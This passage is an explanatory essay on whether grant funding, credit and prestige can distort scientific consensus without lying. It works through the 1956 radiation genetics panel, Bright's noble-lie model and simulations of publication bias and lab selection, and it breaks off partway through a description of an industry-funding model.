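# Incentives and Honesty in Scientific Consensus: Whether Prestige and Grant Funding Distort What Scientists Agree On

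## Scientific consensus and what scientists are rewarded for

Scientists depend on grants, publications and the good opinion of their colleagues. Some critics argue that these needs can keep a whole field committed to a wrong position without anyone lying. They offer an *incentive explanation*, in which specialists hold a position because they are rewarded for it and would continue to hold it even if it were false. Climate science is the best-known target of such explanations.

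Incentives could distort a scientific consensus even if the scientists involved are honest. They might interpret the evidence too favorably, or never get funding to investigate questions whose answers could be awkward. Showing that scientists are honest therefore refutes an accusation of fraud but not an explanation based on incentives. This makes the incentive explanation worth taking seriously, but also fairly easy to assert about any field whose conclusions one dislikes.

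### What counts as a consensus

A scientific consensus is a position that nearly all specialists in a field accept and build on. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker counts only complete agreement among experts as consensus. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has ever met that standard. In Miller's example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet doctors treat patients on the assumption that it does, universities teach it as fact, and the deniers have extreme difficulty getting a hearing. Specialists treat dissenters coldly even when the consensus is right, so outsiders can learn very little from this treatment, which critics of a consensus often cite as a sign that something has gone wrong.

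Miller also separates accepting a claim from believing it. To accept a claim is to take it for granted in one's reasoning, and people can do that deliberately, for practical reasons, without feeling that it is true. Some eighteenth-century scientists who worked with caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, thought it was real, while others regarded it as a useful device. All of them reasoned with it, which is enough for a consensus. This makes the incentive critic's case a little easier, because the critic only has to show that a claim became the convenient one to work with, not that thousands of specialists convinced themselves of something false.

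The obvious way to find out whether a consensus exists is to ask the specialists, but respondents may understand a question differently, and rewording it can change the result. Another way is to read what they publish. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes sorted abstracts that matched the phrase "global climate change" by position and found none in the sceptical camp. This sorting depends on the reader's judgement, so the sociologists Shwed and Bearman wrote an algorithm to find clusters in the network of citations between papers. They assumed that a scientist who cites a paper probably agrees with it. Bruggeman and colleagues then separated approving citations from disapproving ones and got different clusters. Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that separating citations this way reintroduces human judgement.

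In an assessment report, a panel of specialists reviews a whole literature and states where the field stands. The largest in climate science are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, and the US National Climate Assessment. Both have hundreds of authors and go through several rounds of peer review (Zhang 2025, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*).

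In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, and the leading geneticists who drafted it concealed major disagreements among themselves about safe doses. The philosopher John Beatty, whose account Miller retells, found two motives. The geneticists feared that physicists would claim the subject if they did not present a united front, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. Concern for professional standing therefore helped distort a consensus statement by making the geneticists appear to agree more than they did. This differs from a field sincerely agreeing on an error, because the geneticists knew they disagreed.

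### Why outsiders rely on it

Judges, legislators and patients mostly cannot check scientific claims, and several philosophers whom Miller reviews conclude that laypeople have no better option than to trust the specialists. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet also published a mathematical argument for trusting the majority. If specialists judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time, because individual errors cancel out.

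The majority's advantage depends on the 101 people judging independently. If they all follow the same lead, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one of them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes how this can happen without any pressure. The first few people to choose happen to have unrepresentative information, later ones take those choices as evidence, and soon everybody is copying. A shared funder or a shared fear for one's career could have the same effect. To explain a consensus by incentives is to claim that the specialists' judgements are not independent, so the number who agree exaggerates how much they know.

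Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when the specialists use the same standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and the people who agree are socially diverse. These are matters of degree. To show why varied evidence alone is not enough, he imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, supported by population, animal and laboratory studies that were all funded by tobacco companies. The shared funding makes the evidence weaker than its variety suggests. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees about the remedy. He thinks rigorous methods of assessing evidence can be enough, and that diversity among the assessors helps but is not strictly necessary. On either view, an outsider deciding how far to trust a consensus has a reason to look at who pays the specialists, and for what.

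### From grant application to promotion

For a biologist in the first years of running a laboratory at an American university, the main source of money is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. Climate scientists apply to other agencies, but the steps are similar, and NIH is a useful example because it publishes unusually good figures.

The biologist writes a proposal, and the university submits it. NIH makes its awards to institutions, not to individual researchers (NIH, 2026), so the university has its own stake in the outcome. Part of each grant covers indirect costs, meaning buildings, administration and other expenses that belong to no single project. The Congressional Research Service (2026) put these at 28% of the $33 billion that NIH awarded in fiscal year 2024, or $9.3 billion. In February 2025 NIH tried to cap the rate at 15%, but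 a court blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. A university that receives money for indirect costs has a good reason to favour staff who win grants, but it receives the same amount whatever the research finds.

NIH grants are hard to get and getting harder. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows 62,592 applications for research project grants and 8,161 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.5% in 2024 and 21.3% in 2023. NIH thinks part of the drop comes from paying for more of its grants up front. The average award was $675,426. Early-stage investigators did somewhat better. Of the 6,065 who applied for NIH's standard type of grant in 2025, 1,144 got one.

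A panel first judges the scientific merit of a grant application to NIH. Its members are mostly scientists from outside government with expertise in the relevant fields, according to NIH's *Peer Review Process*. An advisory council of scientists and members of the public then reviews the application in light of NIH's mission, and the institute's director makes the final decision. Some institutes used to publish a payline, a score that gave applicants a fair idea of whether they would be funded, but NIH has ended that practice. In *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding Strategy* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026), the directors say they now weigh merit as the reviewers see it, fit with the agency's mission, balance across the programme, career stage, geography and careful use of funds. The director of the National Cancer Institute adds "alignment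 with Administration priorities".

Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research outside medicine, also treat reviewers' opinions as advice and weigh them alongside the agency's other aims. NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal year 2025 and funded 19% of them, according to figures from its financial report reproduced by Monmouth University. Since December 2025, staff have needed only two outside reviews per proposal instead of three, and may do without a panel, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*.

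So the biologist's first large sum of money depends on peers, the same specialists whose consensus the proposal may support or threaten, and then on officials. How much power those officials should have is disputed. In May 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), proposed new rules for all federal grants. As the American Council on Education (2026) summarises them, a senior political appointee would vet every call for proposals, agencies would have to keep awards consistent with their priorities and "the national interest", and peer review would be explicitly advisory. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, reported that Congress had blocked the rule until at least December 11, 2026. In September, reports emerged of a separate order to create a committee, including the budget director, that would sign off on NIH grants. Lim, Everett and Talcott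 (2026), in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback*, wrote that the administration was retreating from the plan but that it could return in another form. The same administration has repeatedly tried to cut research on climate change, according to Mogensen, in *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH* (2026). Because policies like these change, any claim about what government money rewards should specify the country and date.

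If the biologist gets the grant and finds something, the next step is to submit a manuscript to a journal. An editor sends it to a few specialists, usually anonymous to the author, and decides whether to publish it based on their reports. The author receives little or no money for publishing but gains a public, dated claim to the finding. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide that claim into disclosure, the release of the work to the world, and validation, in which other scientists assess its accuracy and importance. They observe that a journal article in biology has traditionally done both at once, so a referee who delays a paper also delays the author's claim to have made the discovery first.

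After some years the university decides whether to promote the biologist, often into a permanent post. Colleagues in the department review the papers and grants and ask specialists elsewhere for letters, and senior administrators approve or refuse. A good reputation can therefore lead to a higher salary and job security, and a good record improves the next grant application. In a small field, the same few people may sit on the grant panel, referee the papers and write the letters, so a young researcher may hesitate to disagree with them even if nobody makes a threat.

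### Credit, and why it goes to whoever is first

Scientists are rewarded with *credit*, the recognition they earn from colleagues through publications, citations, prizes and academic posts. The sociologist Robert Merton made the pursuit of credit central to the study of science. He noticed that eminent scientists often get more credit than obscure ones for comparable work, a pattern he named the Matthew effect.

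The main rule for allocating credit in science is the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh rule benefits society by spreading effort across competing research programmes. Scientists have less reason to join a crowded programme if the runner-up gets nothing. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, replies that this defence assumes published findings hold up when others repeat them. The rule discourages scientists from checking, since anyone who repeats a known result is not first.

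Scientists' desire for credit can strengthen or weaken a consensus, and knowing that they want credit does not settle which. Grant panels fund proposals that strike them as sensible, and referees more readily accept papers that fit what they already think. But scientists rarely become famous for confirming what everyone knew, while the first person to show that a whole field is mistaken gets a great deal of credit. Suppose a successful challenge brings as much credit as twenty ordinary papers and takes the effort of one. It then has a higher expected return than an ordinary paper if its chance of success is above one in twenty. That chance is higher when the consensus is false, because the contrary evidence is there to find, and lower when sceptical panels refuse to fund the search. A young researcher without a permanent post may also be unable to wait for the credit. In some formal models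 of the reward system, credit-seekers spread into unpopular topics, and in others a field drifts towards safe ones.

### What the climate consensus covers

Nearly all climate scientists accept that the planet is warming and that human activity, chiefly the burning of fossil fuels, is the main cause. They disagree on exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will bring and how much damage will follow, and what to do about it is a political and economic question as well as a scientific one. The extent of the damage was at issue in a 2025 dispute in the United States. Five authors picked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright, all sceptical of the leading assessments of climate impacts, wrote that warming from carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", a claim that assumes the warming is real. Wright called climate change "a real physical phenomenon",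 though not a top problem. The National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, reviewed the evidence gathered since 2009 and concluded that the case for regarding greenhouse gases as a danger had grown stronger, while more than 85 scientists contributed to a line-by-line critique of the five authors' report. One of the five, Judith Curry, answered that the enforcement of a "consensus" had long hidden disagreements of this kind. Her complaint, as Zhang reports it, concerns how specialists analyse and present the evidence on climate impacts, and even if it were entirely right, it would not weaken the case that humans are the main cause of the warming.

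## Lying, slanting and sincere error

A disagreement of the kind Curry describes can stay hidden because specialists know about it and keep quiet, because they have persuaded themselves not to take it seriously, or because the people who disagree never got a grant or a publication. Only the first is dishonest. In all three cases, an outsider sees a literature in which everybody seems to agree.

### Lying, misleading and bad faith

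*Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying as saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive. Some philosophers drop the intent to deceive, since a witness can lie by denying what the whole courtroom has watched on film, without hoping to fool anyone. Under either definition, a scientist who reports a wrong measurement that she trusts is not lying, because she believes what she says.

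Deception is broader than lying. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines it roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes true statements that mislead and the deliberate withholding of information when this leads someone to a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), philosophers disagree about whether merely preventing people from acquiring a true belief counts as deceiving them. That question matters in science because omitting information is much easier than inventing it.

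*Dishonesty* means trying to make others believe something one does not believe, whether by false statements or by misleading true ones. Carson's definition of deception requires success, but a scientist who invents data is dishonest even if nobody is fooled.

*Bad faith* means taking part in an inquiry while hiding one's real aim or view of the evidence. A person can act in bad faith even if every sentence he writes is sincere. For example, a referee might recommend rejecting a rival's manuscript and list five real faults, when his aim is to delay the rival until his own paper is out. He would have forgiven the same faults in a friend's work, and he knows the editor will mistake his report for a judgement of quality.

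### Four authors of one wrong result

Suppose a journal publishes a field trial reporting that coating wheat seed with a soil bacterium raised yields by 12%, when in fact the coating does nothing. Four different authors could each have written this paper word for word.

The fabricator never harvested half of her plots and made up the figures. She may well believe that the coating works and think of the harvest as a formality. But she knows she did not take the measurements she reports, and she intends her readers to believe she did. She is plainly to blame. Her raw data, or the lack of it, would expose her, as would harvest records that do not match the paper.

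The concealer ran the whole trial and printed only true statements, but she knew that the coated plots lay at the wet end of the field, which could explain the better yields, and she left this out. She doubts her result and intends her readers not to share those doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists as an open question whether lying is morally worse than deceiving, but a farmer who buys the coating loses the same money whether the researcher fabricated the result or concealed the flaw. Her best defence is that every paper leaves things out, so the case against her depends on showing that she knew the omission mattered. A field map would show that the plots were badly placed, but showing that she had noticed would take a notebook entry or a message to a colleague.

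The self-persuader found no effect. She then looked harder at three uncoated plots with suspiciously high yields, decided that someone had weighed the grain wrongly, and dropped them. She split the data by wheat variety and by year until a clear gain appeared. She believes the result and wants to inform people. This is *motivated reasoning*, in which she sincerely judges evidence less strictly when it supports the result she wants. If the high-yielding plots had been coated, she would not have looked for weighing errors.

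She also used a *questionable research practice*, which means cutting corners without fabricating anything, for example by reporting only the analyses that worked. Suppose a useless treatment passes the usual statistical test by luck one time in twenty. If she tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above the 5% that her readers assume. She did not lie, but she is to blame for skipping well-known precautions, such as fixing the analysis in advance or having the grain weighed by someone who did not know which plots were coated. Anyone with the full data and a list of the analyses she tried could expose the problem. Asking her would not help much, because she sincerely believes the result and would defend it.

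The unlucky author did everything properly. Nineteen other teams tested the coating with equal care and found nothing, but none of them published, because journals had little interest in a seed coating that does not work. If each team has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, the chance that at least one of the twenty gets one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. She has good intentions and reasonably believes her result. Her error comes from a *selection effect*, a slant in what gets funded, published or promoted, which can arise even when no individual is biased. This kind is called *publication bias*, the greater chance that striking or welcome results are published. Inspecting her notebooks would not reveal the error. Somebody would have to find the other nineteen teams, or consult a register where all twenty had to announce their trials beforehand.

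The label "questionable research practice" describes an act, whereas dishonesty and motivated reasoning are states of mind, so the same act can involve either. A researcher who drops three awkward plots is being dishonest if she knows they are sound, but is engaged in motivated reasoning if she has convinced herself that they are faulty. The published papers would be identical in both cases, and the data files might be too. Private correspondence can sometimes distinguish the two, which is why critics took an interest in the climate researchers' leaked emails, but it would not reveal a mistake that the author had made unknowingly.

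### Consensus by agreement and consensus by misfortune

Miller draws a similar line for whole fields. In a *non-cognitive consensus*, people deliberately settle on a position although they know it falls short of knowledge, perhaps to advance a policy, protect their standing or win material support. Dissenters may keep silent, or even express views they do not hold, inside the expert community as well as outside it. Miller discounts such a consensus because these people would probably have formed it whether or not the position was true.

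The members of a consensus can also suffer what Miller calls *epistemic misfortune*, in which they are justified in their view, or seem to be, but something systematically misleads them. The available evidence may be misleading, as it is for anyone who reads only the published wheat trial. Specialists may share a prejudice, or different prejudices may push them towards the same falsehood. Miller considers people merely biased if careful reflection would lead them to notice the bias and correct it. In epistemic misfortune, they have little or no chance of correcting themselves without outside help.

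Rewards might lead specialists to assert what they privately doubt, or might shape the evidence and how they read it so that they never doubt at all. Critics often slide from one claim to the other, but the two need different evidence. A private letter admitting doubt would support the first, while under the second, private letters would show sincere conviction.

### The geneticists of 1956

Miller's example of a non-cognitive consensus is the 1956 report on atomic radiation, whose drafters hid their disagreements. His source, Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), describes a group weighing the value of reaching consensus against the value of reporting accurately how far its members disagreed. Beatty compares the wish to address the public with one voice to the idea that parents should put aside their differences over child-rearing and give their children one answer. He adds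 that experts without a good track record have more reason to play down their disputes. Robin Hanson, who quotes these passages in *Masking Expert Disagreement*, asks whether outsiders may then infer that experts who hide disagreement have a poor record, know less than they pretend, or treat the public like children. That suspicion seems fair, but it doesn't show whether what the experts agreed to say was wrong.

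The panel concluded that any dose of radiation, however small, causes some harmful mutations, and that the harm rises in proportion to the dose. This linear no-threshold model displaced the older assumption that doses below some threshold are safe. The panel masked disagreement only partly. In the technical version, published in *Science*, it gave estimates from 5 to 150 roentgens for the dose that would double the natural mutation rate, and said that some geneticists did not find one of its main calculations meaningful. It also said that geneticists did not disagree about fundamental conclusions.

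Most people read the Academy's Report to the Public, a separate version, which it sent to every public library in the United States. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, found letters from February 1960 in which four panel members said the panel had never approved this version. *Scientific American* staff had written it in a hurry because the Academy wanted to publish on the same day as a British report. The panel's chairman, the mathematician Warren Weaver, oversaw them. The public read that human mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful". Hermann Muller, the Nobel laureate who discovered that radiation causes mutations, called this an "unpardonable overstatement". None of the four had corrected it in public. They objected in 1960 because a staff member had copied the old wording into the draft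 of a new report.

Calabrese and Giordano suggest that the members kept quiet because of money, though they concede that this is speculation. Weaver, the panel's chairman, was also an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported several members' research. In February 1956 he told the panel that he would press the foundation for substantial new funding for genetics if they ended up with "a real case for it", an offer he introduced as "the dangerous remark". This is good evidence that the panel had an incentive and that Weaver knew how the offer would sound, but weak evidence that the money changed anybody's conclusion. In 1939, seventeen years before the offer, Muller's student Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri had already presented experiments pointing to no safe threshold, according to *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*. The four letters also concern the wording of the public version and its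 missing approval, and do not show that their writers had secretly given up the no-threshold view.

In other papers, Calabrese goes much further, accusing the panel of misrepresenting the research record and suppressing some members' calculations. Jan Beyea reviewed the literature of the time for *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* and found that it overwhelmingly favoured a linear response and that the panel had suppressed nothing. Beyea attributes Calabrese's charge of bias to a misreading of the texts. The letters show that the public got an unapproved summary and no correction, but the claim that the geneticists falsified the science is contested and looks weak.

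The same small group also made at least one sincere mistake. Most radiation geneticists, including the panel member William Russell, thought that radiation damage could never be repaired, so only the total dose mattered and not how quickly a person received it. In 1958 Russell published experiments in which mouse reproductive cells did repair mutations when the radiation came at a low rate. Muller confirmed the effect in fruit flies, and the panel included it in the 1960 report. By Miller's test this was an ordinary shared error and not epistemic misfortune, because the people who held the view were able to find out that it was wrong. Calabrese and Giordano say, however, that in 1959 Russell also found no effect on the lifespan of mice whose fathers had received a very large dose, and concealed this result for some 34 years.

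Goldstein and Stawkowski (2026), in *Of Epistemes and Insects*, suspect a deeper slant in the field, a possible "*Drosophila* bias". Many leading geneticists had trained on *Drosophila*, a hardy, fast-breeding fruit fly. Goldstein and Stawkowski think this made resilience look normal and still leads specialists to dismiss evidence of damage in butterflies after the Fukushima nuclear accident. If so, it would be a case of misfortune, since the slant would lie in what counts as evidence. It would also point the opposite way from Calabrese's accusation. He thinks the geneticists exaggerated the danger of radiation, while Goldstein and Stawkowski think their choice of animal made people underrate it. Both could be partly right, so the existence of a bias isn't enough to show the direction of an error.

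A group can reach agreement without hiding dissent. Beatty and Moore (2010) recommend that it adopt a joint position while accurately reporting that a minority still disagrees. They argue that having a minority the majority cannot dismiss improves the deliberation behind the conclusion.

### Lying for the sake of the truth

The geneticists who wanted to speak with one voice were protecting their profession, but they also wanted the public to take seriously a danger they believed in. In *On fraud*, the philosopher Bright (2016) used a model and found that caring about the truth can give scientists new reasons to lie. The model tests the usual view among reformers of science, that scientists cheat because they want credit and would cheat less if they cared more about getting things right.

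In Bright's model, the scholars in a field try to answer one question and agree on the list of possible answers. The true answer is fixed before they begin. Each scholar investigates and privately gets a result that favours one answer and raises her confidence in it. The results are independent of each other, and any of them may be wrong. Every scholar then publicly announces an answer, which need not be the one her result favoured. Finally, the community settles on an answer by a kind of election, about which Bright assumes only that an extra supporter never hurts an answer's chances.

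Scholars differ in what they want. A credit seeker gets a payoff of 1 if the community settles on the answer she announced, and 0 otherwise. A truth seeker gets 1 if the community settles on the true answer, whoever announced it. A mixed type gets 1 only if the community settles on the true answer and she announced it. Each chooses the announcement with the highest expected payoff. Bright says a scholar has an incentive to commit fraud when that announcement differs from the answer her own result favoured.

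His worked example has three scholars and a majority vote. Here are the third scholar's payoffs on a yes-or-no question when the true answer is yes.

| Her two colleagues announce | She announces | The community settles on | Credit seeker | Truth seeker | Mixed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one of each | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
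| one of each | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no, no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no, no | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the true answer is no, the same table holds with "yes" and "no" swapped.

The first two rows show the familiar worry about careerism. If both colleagues are going to say yes and the credit seeker's own experiment came out no, she does better by going along with them. But suppose a scientist expects her colleagues to split, so that her announcement will decide the matter. She was 90% sure of yes beforehand, and because her experiment was rough, its no result only lowers that to 80%. The credit seeker wins whichever answer she gives, so she has no reason to misreport her result. The truth seeker's chance of a payoff is 0.8 if she announces yes and 0.2 if she honestly announces no, so she lies, as does the mixed type.

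A small risk of getting caught deters the credit seeker but not the truth seeker. If that risk lowers the payoff from lying by 0.05, the credit seeker gets 1 for honesty and 0.95 for lying, so honesty is now strictly better for her. The truth seeker gets 0.2 for honesty and 0.75 for lying, so she still lies. If the penalty is *c* and the probability that the true answer is yes is *p*, she lies whenever *p* − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*. With a penalty of 0.05, she lies whenever she is more than 52.5% sure that her own experiment misled her.

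Bright calls these noble lies. The noble liar believes the conclusion she wants her colleagues to accept, but she misleads them by letting them think that her experiment supported it. Showing that scientists sincerely believe their conclusions therefore does not show that they reported their data honestly.

He proves that turning a credit seeker into a mixed type can reduce the temptation to lie only in situations where she thinks she cannot sway the field, which is where a lie does the least harm. Where she thinks she can sway it, the change may create a new temptation. This is a problem for reformers, since a few eminent scientists do sway their fields and presumably know it. Pure truth seekers are still tempted in some situations, but in strictly fewer than mixed types. This partly supports the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held in 1898 that truth should be the only aim of science.

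The result reverses if scholars are extremely confident in their own work. If a scholar got the answer no from her experiment and is practically certain that it is right, then, as she sees it, the field can reach the truth only by agreeing with her. Neither a truth seeker nor a mixed type would then gain by misreporting, though a credit seeker still might if she expects to lose the vote. Bright does not recommend such confidence as a cure. A scholar this confident would trust her own experiment even if she expected everyone else in the field to report the opposite, so she would learn little from her colleagues. She also closely resembles the self-persuader with her wheat. Bright would rather explore making science less hierarchical, so that fewer people feel that the outcome depends on them.

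The model omits publication bias, since scholars can publish any answer they like. It also treats payoffs as all or nothing and gives no extra reward for being first. Bright's results show which people benefit from lying in which situations, and he says that nobody can predict the effect of changing scientists' motives without knowing which situations they think they are in. Surveys are needed to estimate how often scientists actually lie. Bright also argues, in *Why Do Scientists Lie?* (2021), that some of the institutions that make science successful encourage fraud.

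The noble lie has at least one historical precedent. According to Bright's account of work by the historians Daston and Galison, the makers of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century scientific atlases drew idealised specimens instead of the ones in front of them, for fear that readers would take one plant's peculiarities for the typical form. They did this openly and with their colleagues' approval, so they deceived nobody. A botanist who did the same today without telling anyone would probably face a charge of misconduct.

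### What good and bad faith say about truth

A scientific consensus can be wrong even when everyone in the field is sincere, because some researchers may have persuaded themselves of a false claim and others may have been misled by chance results. Honest scholars could also make the same mistake if they all used an instrument with the same fault. Bright's model excludes this possibility by assuming that scholars receive independent signals.

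A consensus can be true even if bad faith helped produce it. The noble liar in the example has an 80% chance of being right, and if her judgement is sound, her lie moves the field towards the truth. Bright allows that such lies could do more good than harm if scientists were very reliable at spotting misleading data. But the liar's colleagues can no longer check her judgement, because they have the wrong record of what she found.

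Bad faith destroys the agreement's value as evidence. If a group would have announced the same thing whether or not it was true, hearing the announcement should leave a listener exactly as confident as before. Miller compares a belief that is true by luck to reading the right time off a broken watch. Someone who learns that the watch is broken loses his reason for thinking it is noon, but he has not learned that it isn't noon, and he needs to check another clock.

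Calabrese and his colleague Paul Selby have argued that the modern no-threshold model of radiation risk rests on the evidence of Weaver's 1956 panel. Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, in *Response to Calabrese and Selby*, answer that it rests mainly on studies of cancer in people, including Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs and nuclear workers, with support from laboratory biology. They cite direct evidence of extra leukaemia and thyroid cancer after childhood doses below 100 milligray, a fairly low dose, and find little or no sign of a threshold, though the true curve may bend slightly below a straight line. This evidence does not depend on whether Weaver's panel behaved well. Regulators also adopted the model partly out of prudence. In 1965 the International Commission on Radiological Protection wrote that its assumption of no threshold "may be incorrect", but that it was unlikely to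 lead anyone to underestimate the risks. Like the 1956 panel, the commission took a common position on a question it could not settle, and it told its readers so.

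## How rewards can mislead honest scientists

Bright's noble liar chooses to misreport her experiment. Rewards can also mislead a field when nobody lies, by affecting which results are published, which methods students learn, what scientists choose to study, who has funding and who risks disagreeing. Philosophers and social scientists have modelled most of these effects, usually by simulating scientists who never cheat. These models show that honest scientists could reach wrong conclusions under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold.

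### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. When a hypothesis is true, their methods detect it 80% of the time, which is called the *power* of the test. When it is false, they still get a positive result 5% of the time. The researchers will therefore find 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results are wrong. This can happen without any misconduct, because false hypotheses outnumber true ones by nine to one and even a small error rate produces many false results.

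The researchers also have 875 negative results, of which only 20 are wrong. If journals printed all 1,000 results, 6.5% would be wrong, compared with 36% if they printed only the 125 positive ones. Publication bias can therefore raise the share of wrong results in journals without affecting any experiment, because the results it removes are mostly correct.

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) model competing laboratories and assume that positive results on new hypotheses are always published and negative ones never are. This assumption is extreme, but they think it is fairly close to normal practice. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, for example, used to reject failed replications of studies it had published, and many researchers whose hypotheses fail never submit the results.

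### Why careless labs multiply

Now suppose the researchers loosen their methods, so that 20% of the false hypotheses give a positive result. They still find the 80 true effects, but also 180 false ones, so 69% of their positive results are wrong. Because they have 260 results to publish instead of 125, a hiring committee that counted papers would rate them higher.

Smaldino and McElreath built their model around this advantage. They simulated 100 labs, each with a certain statistical power and a certain level of effort, or care in design and analysis. More effort lowers the false-positive rate but takes more time. In one version, a careful lab with a 5% false-positive rate starts a new study in 62.5% of periods, and a careless lab with a 20% rate does so in 76.5%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the careless lab gets about two and a half times as many publishable results.

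In the model, an old lab closes at the end of each period and a new one opens. The new lab copies the methods of the most successful lab in a random sample of ten, with small random changes, much as graduate students carry their supervisors' habits into their own labs. Nobody in the model cheats or notices the incentive, but effort still falls over the generations and false results come to dominate the published record.

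In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, having labs repeat each other's studies did not stop effort from collapsing, even under very favourable conditions. A repeat earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed a repeat lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort declined more slowly when half of all studies had to be repeats, but it still fell to the minimum. With enough repeats, the average careful lab did better than the average careless one. But a few careless labs were lucky and never got caught, and they had the highest scores and the most successors.

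As evidence that something like this has happened, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering work from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved in half a century, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. The result fits the model, but the high cost of large studies could also explain it.

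The model depends on the assumption that labs pick hypotheses at random. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) instead let labs improve their choices by studying earlier research and developing theory. A lab that made no effort picked hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, while a lab that made a great effort could approach 25%. Careful labs then outcompeted careless ones, because labs that cut corners chose worse hypotheses and had fewer positive results to publish. False positives fell almost to the lowest rate that the methods allowed. But when Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort, careless labs took over again.

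In Stewart and Plotkin's model, carelessness is also stable, so a field that starts out careless can stay that way. Careful research prevails only if the field's methods can achieve low error rates and its theory is good enough to separate likely ideas from unlikely ones. Pressure to publish should therefore do the most harm in fields with weak theory, and Stewart and Plotkin think better theory is especially necessary in the social sciences.

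### Safe topics

Students also learn from their supervisors what kind of problem to work on. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the same model to test whether this makes a field too cautious. Half of the model's 100 labs do conservative work, which succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. The other half do risky work, which succeeds much less often but earns several times as much credit when it does. In a typical setting, about a third of the risk-taking labs never succeed, and the best succeed 18% of the time.

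When a risky success earned ten units, risk-taking labs took over the field as often as conservative ones, even though they averaged only about 0.5 units per round against 0.8 for the conservative labs. Their earnings varied more, so a few of them earned a great deal of credit, and those few trained the next generation. Stronger competition helped the risk-takers further, which goes against the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition for jobs makes science more conservative.

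O'Connor then varied how much of a supervisor's success a student inherits. An economist who builds models of household bargaining can teach a student to build more of them, but Einstein could not have taught a student to repeat his discoveries. When the students of risk-takers had to start a new project with its own chance of success, conservative labs tended to take over. O'Connor calls this a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that it shows the process could make a field conservative. She also notes that her model omits young researchers' need to publish quickly to get a job, which probably favours safe work.

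A field of cautious labs could report everything accurately and still never test an assumption on which all their projects rely. If one of the 45 false results in the example became such an assumption, cautious researchers would cite it without checking it.

### Funders who choose their scientists

Many heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, and around 1980 many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how researchers tested these drugs. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make some arrhythmias worse, and his group judged the drugs by counting deaths. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked only whether the drugs made arrhythmias less frequent, which took days or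 weeks. Counting deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. The companies did not have to change anybody's mind. Morganroth, for example, recommended much the same methods before and after he received their money. But the money made these researchers very productive, and they went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on government advisory panels. By 1986 researchers without industry funding were using the quick method too. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Some of the industry-funded researchers helped to lead that trial, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had bought them.

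To test whether rewards could mislead scientists who lack even unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers who choose between giving a drug and giving nothing. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. Each researcher tries whichever option seems better, then rationally revises that opinion using their own results and their colleagues'. Their methods differ, so one researcher may record a 49% success rate for the drug where another records 42%. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates its drug's success rate by more than a set margin. Newcomers learn their methods from existing researchers, most often from the productive ones.

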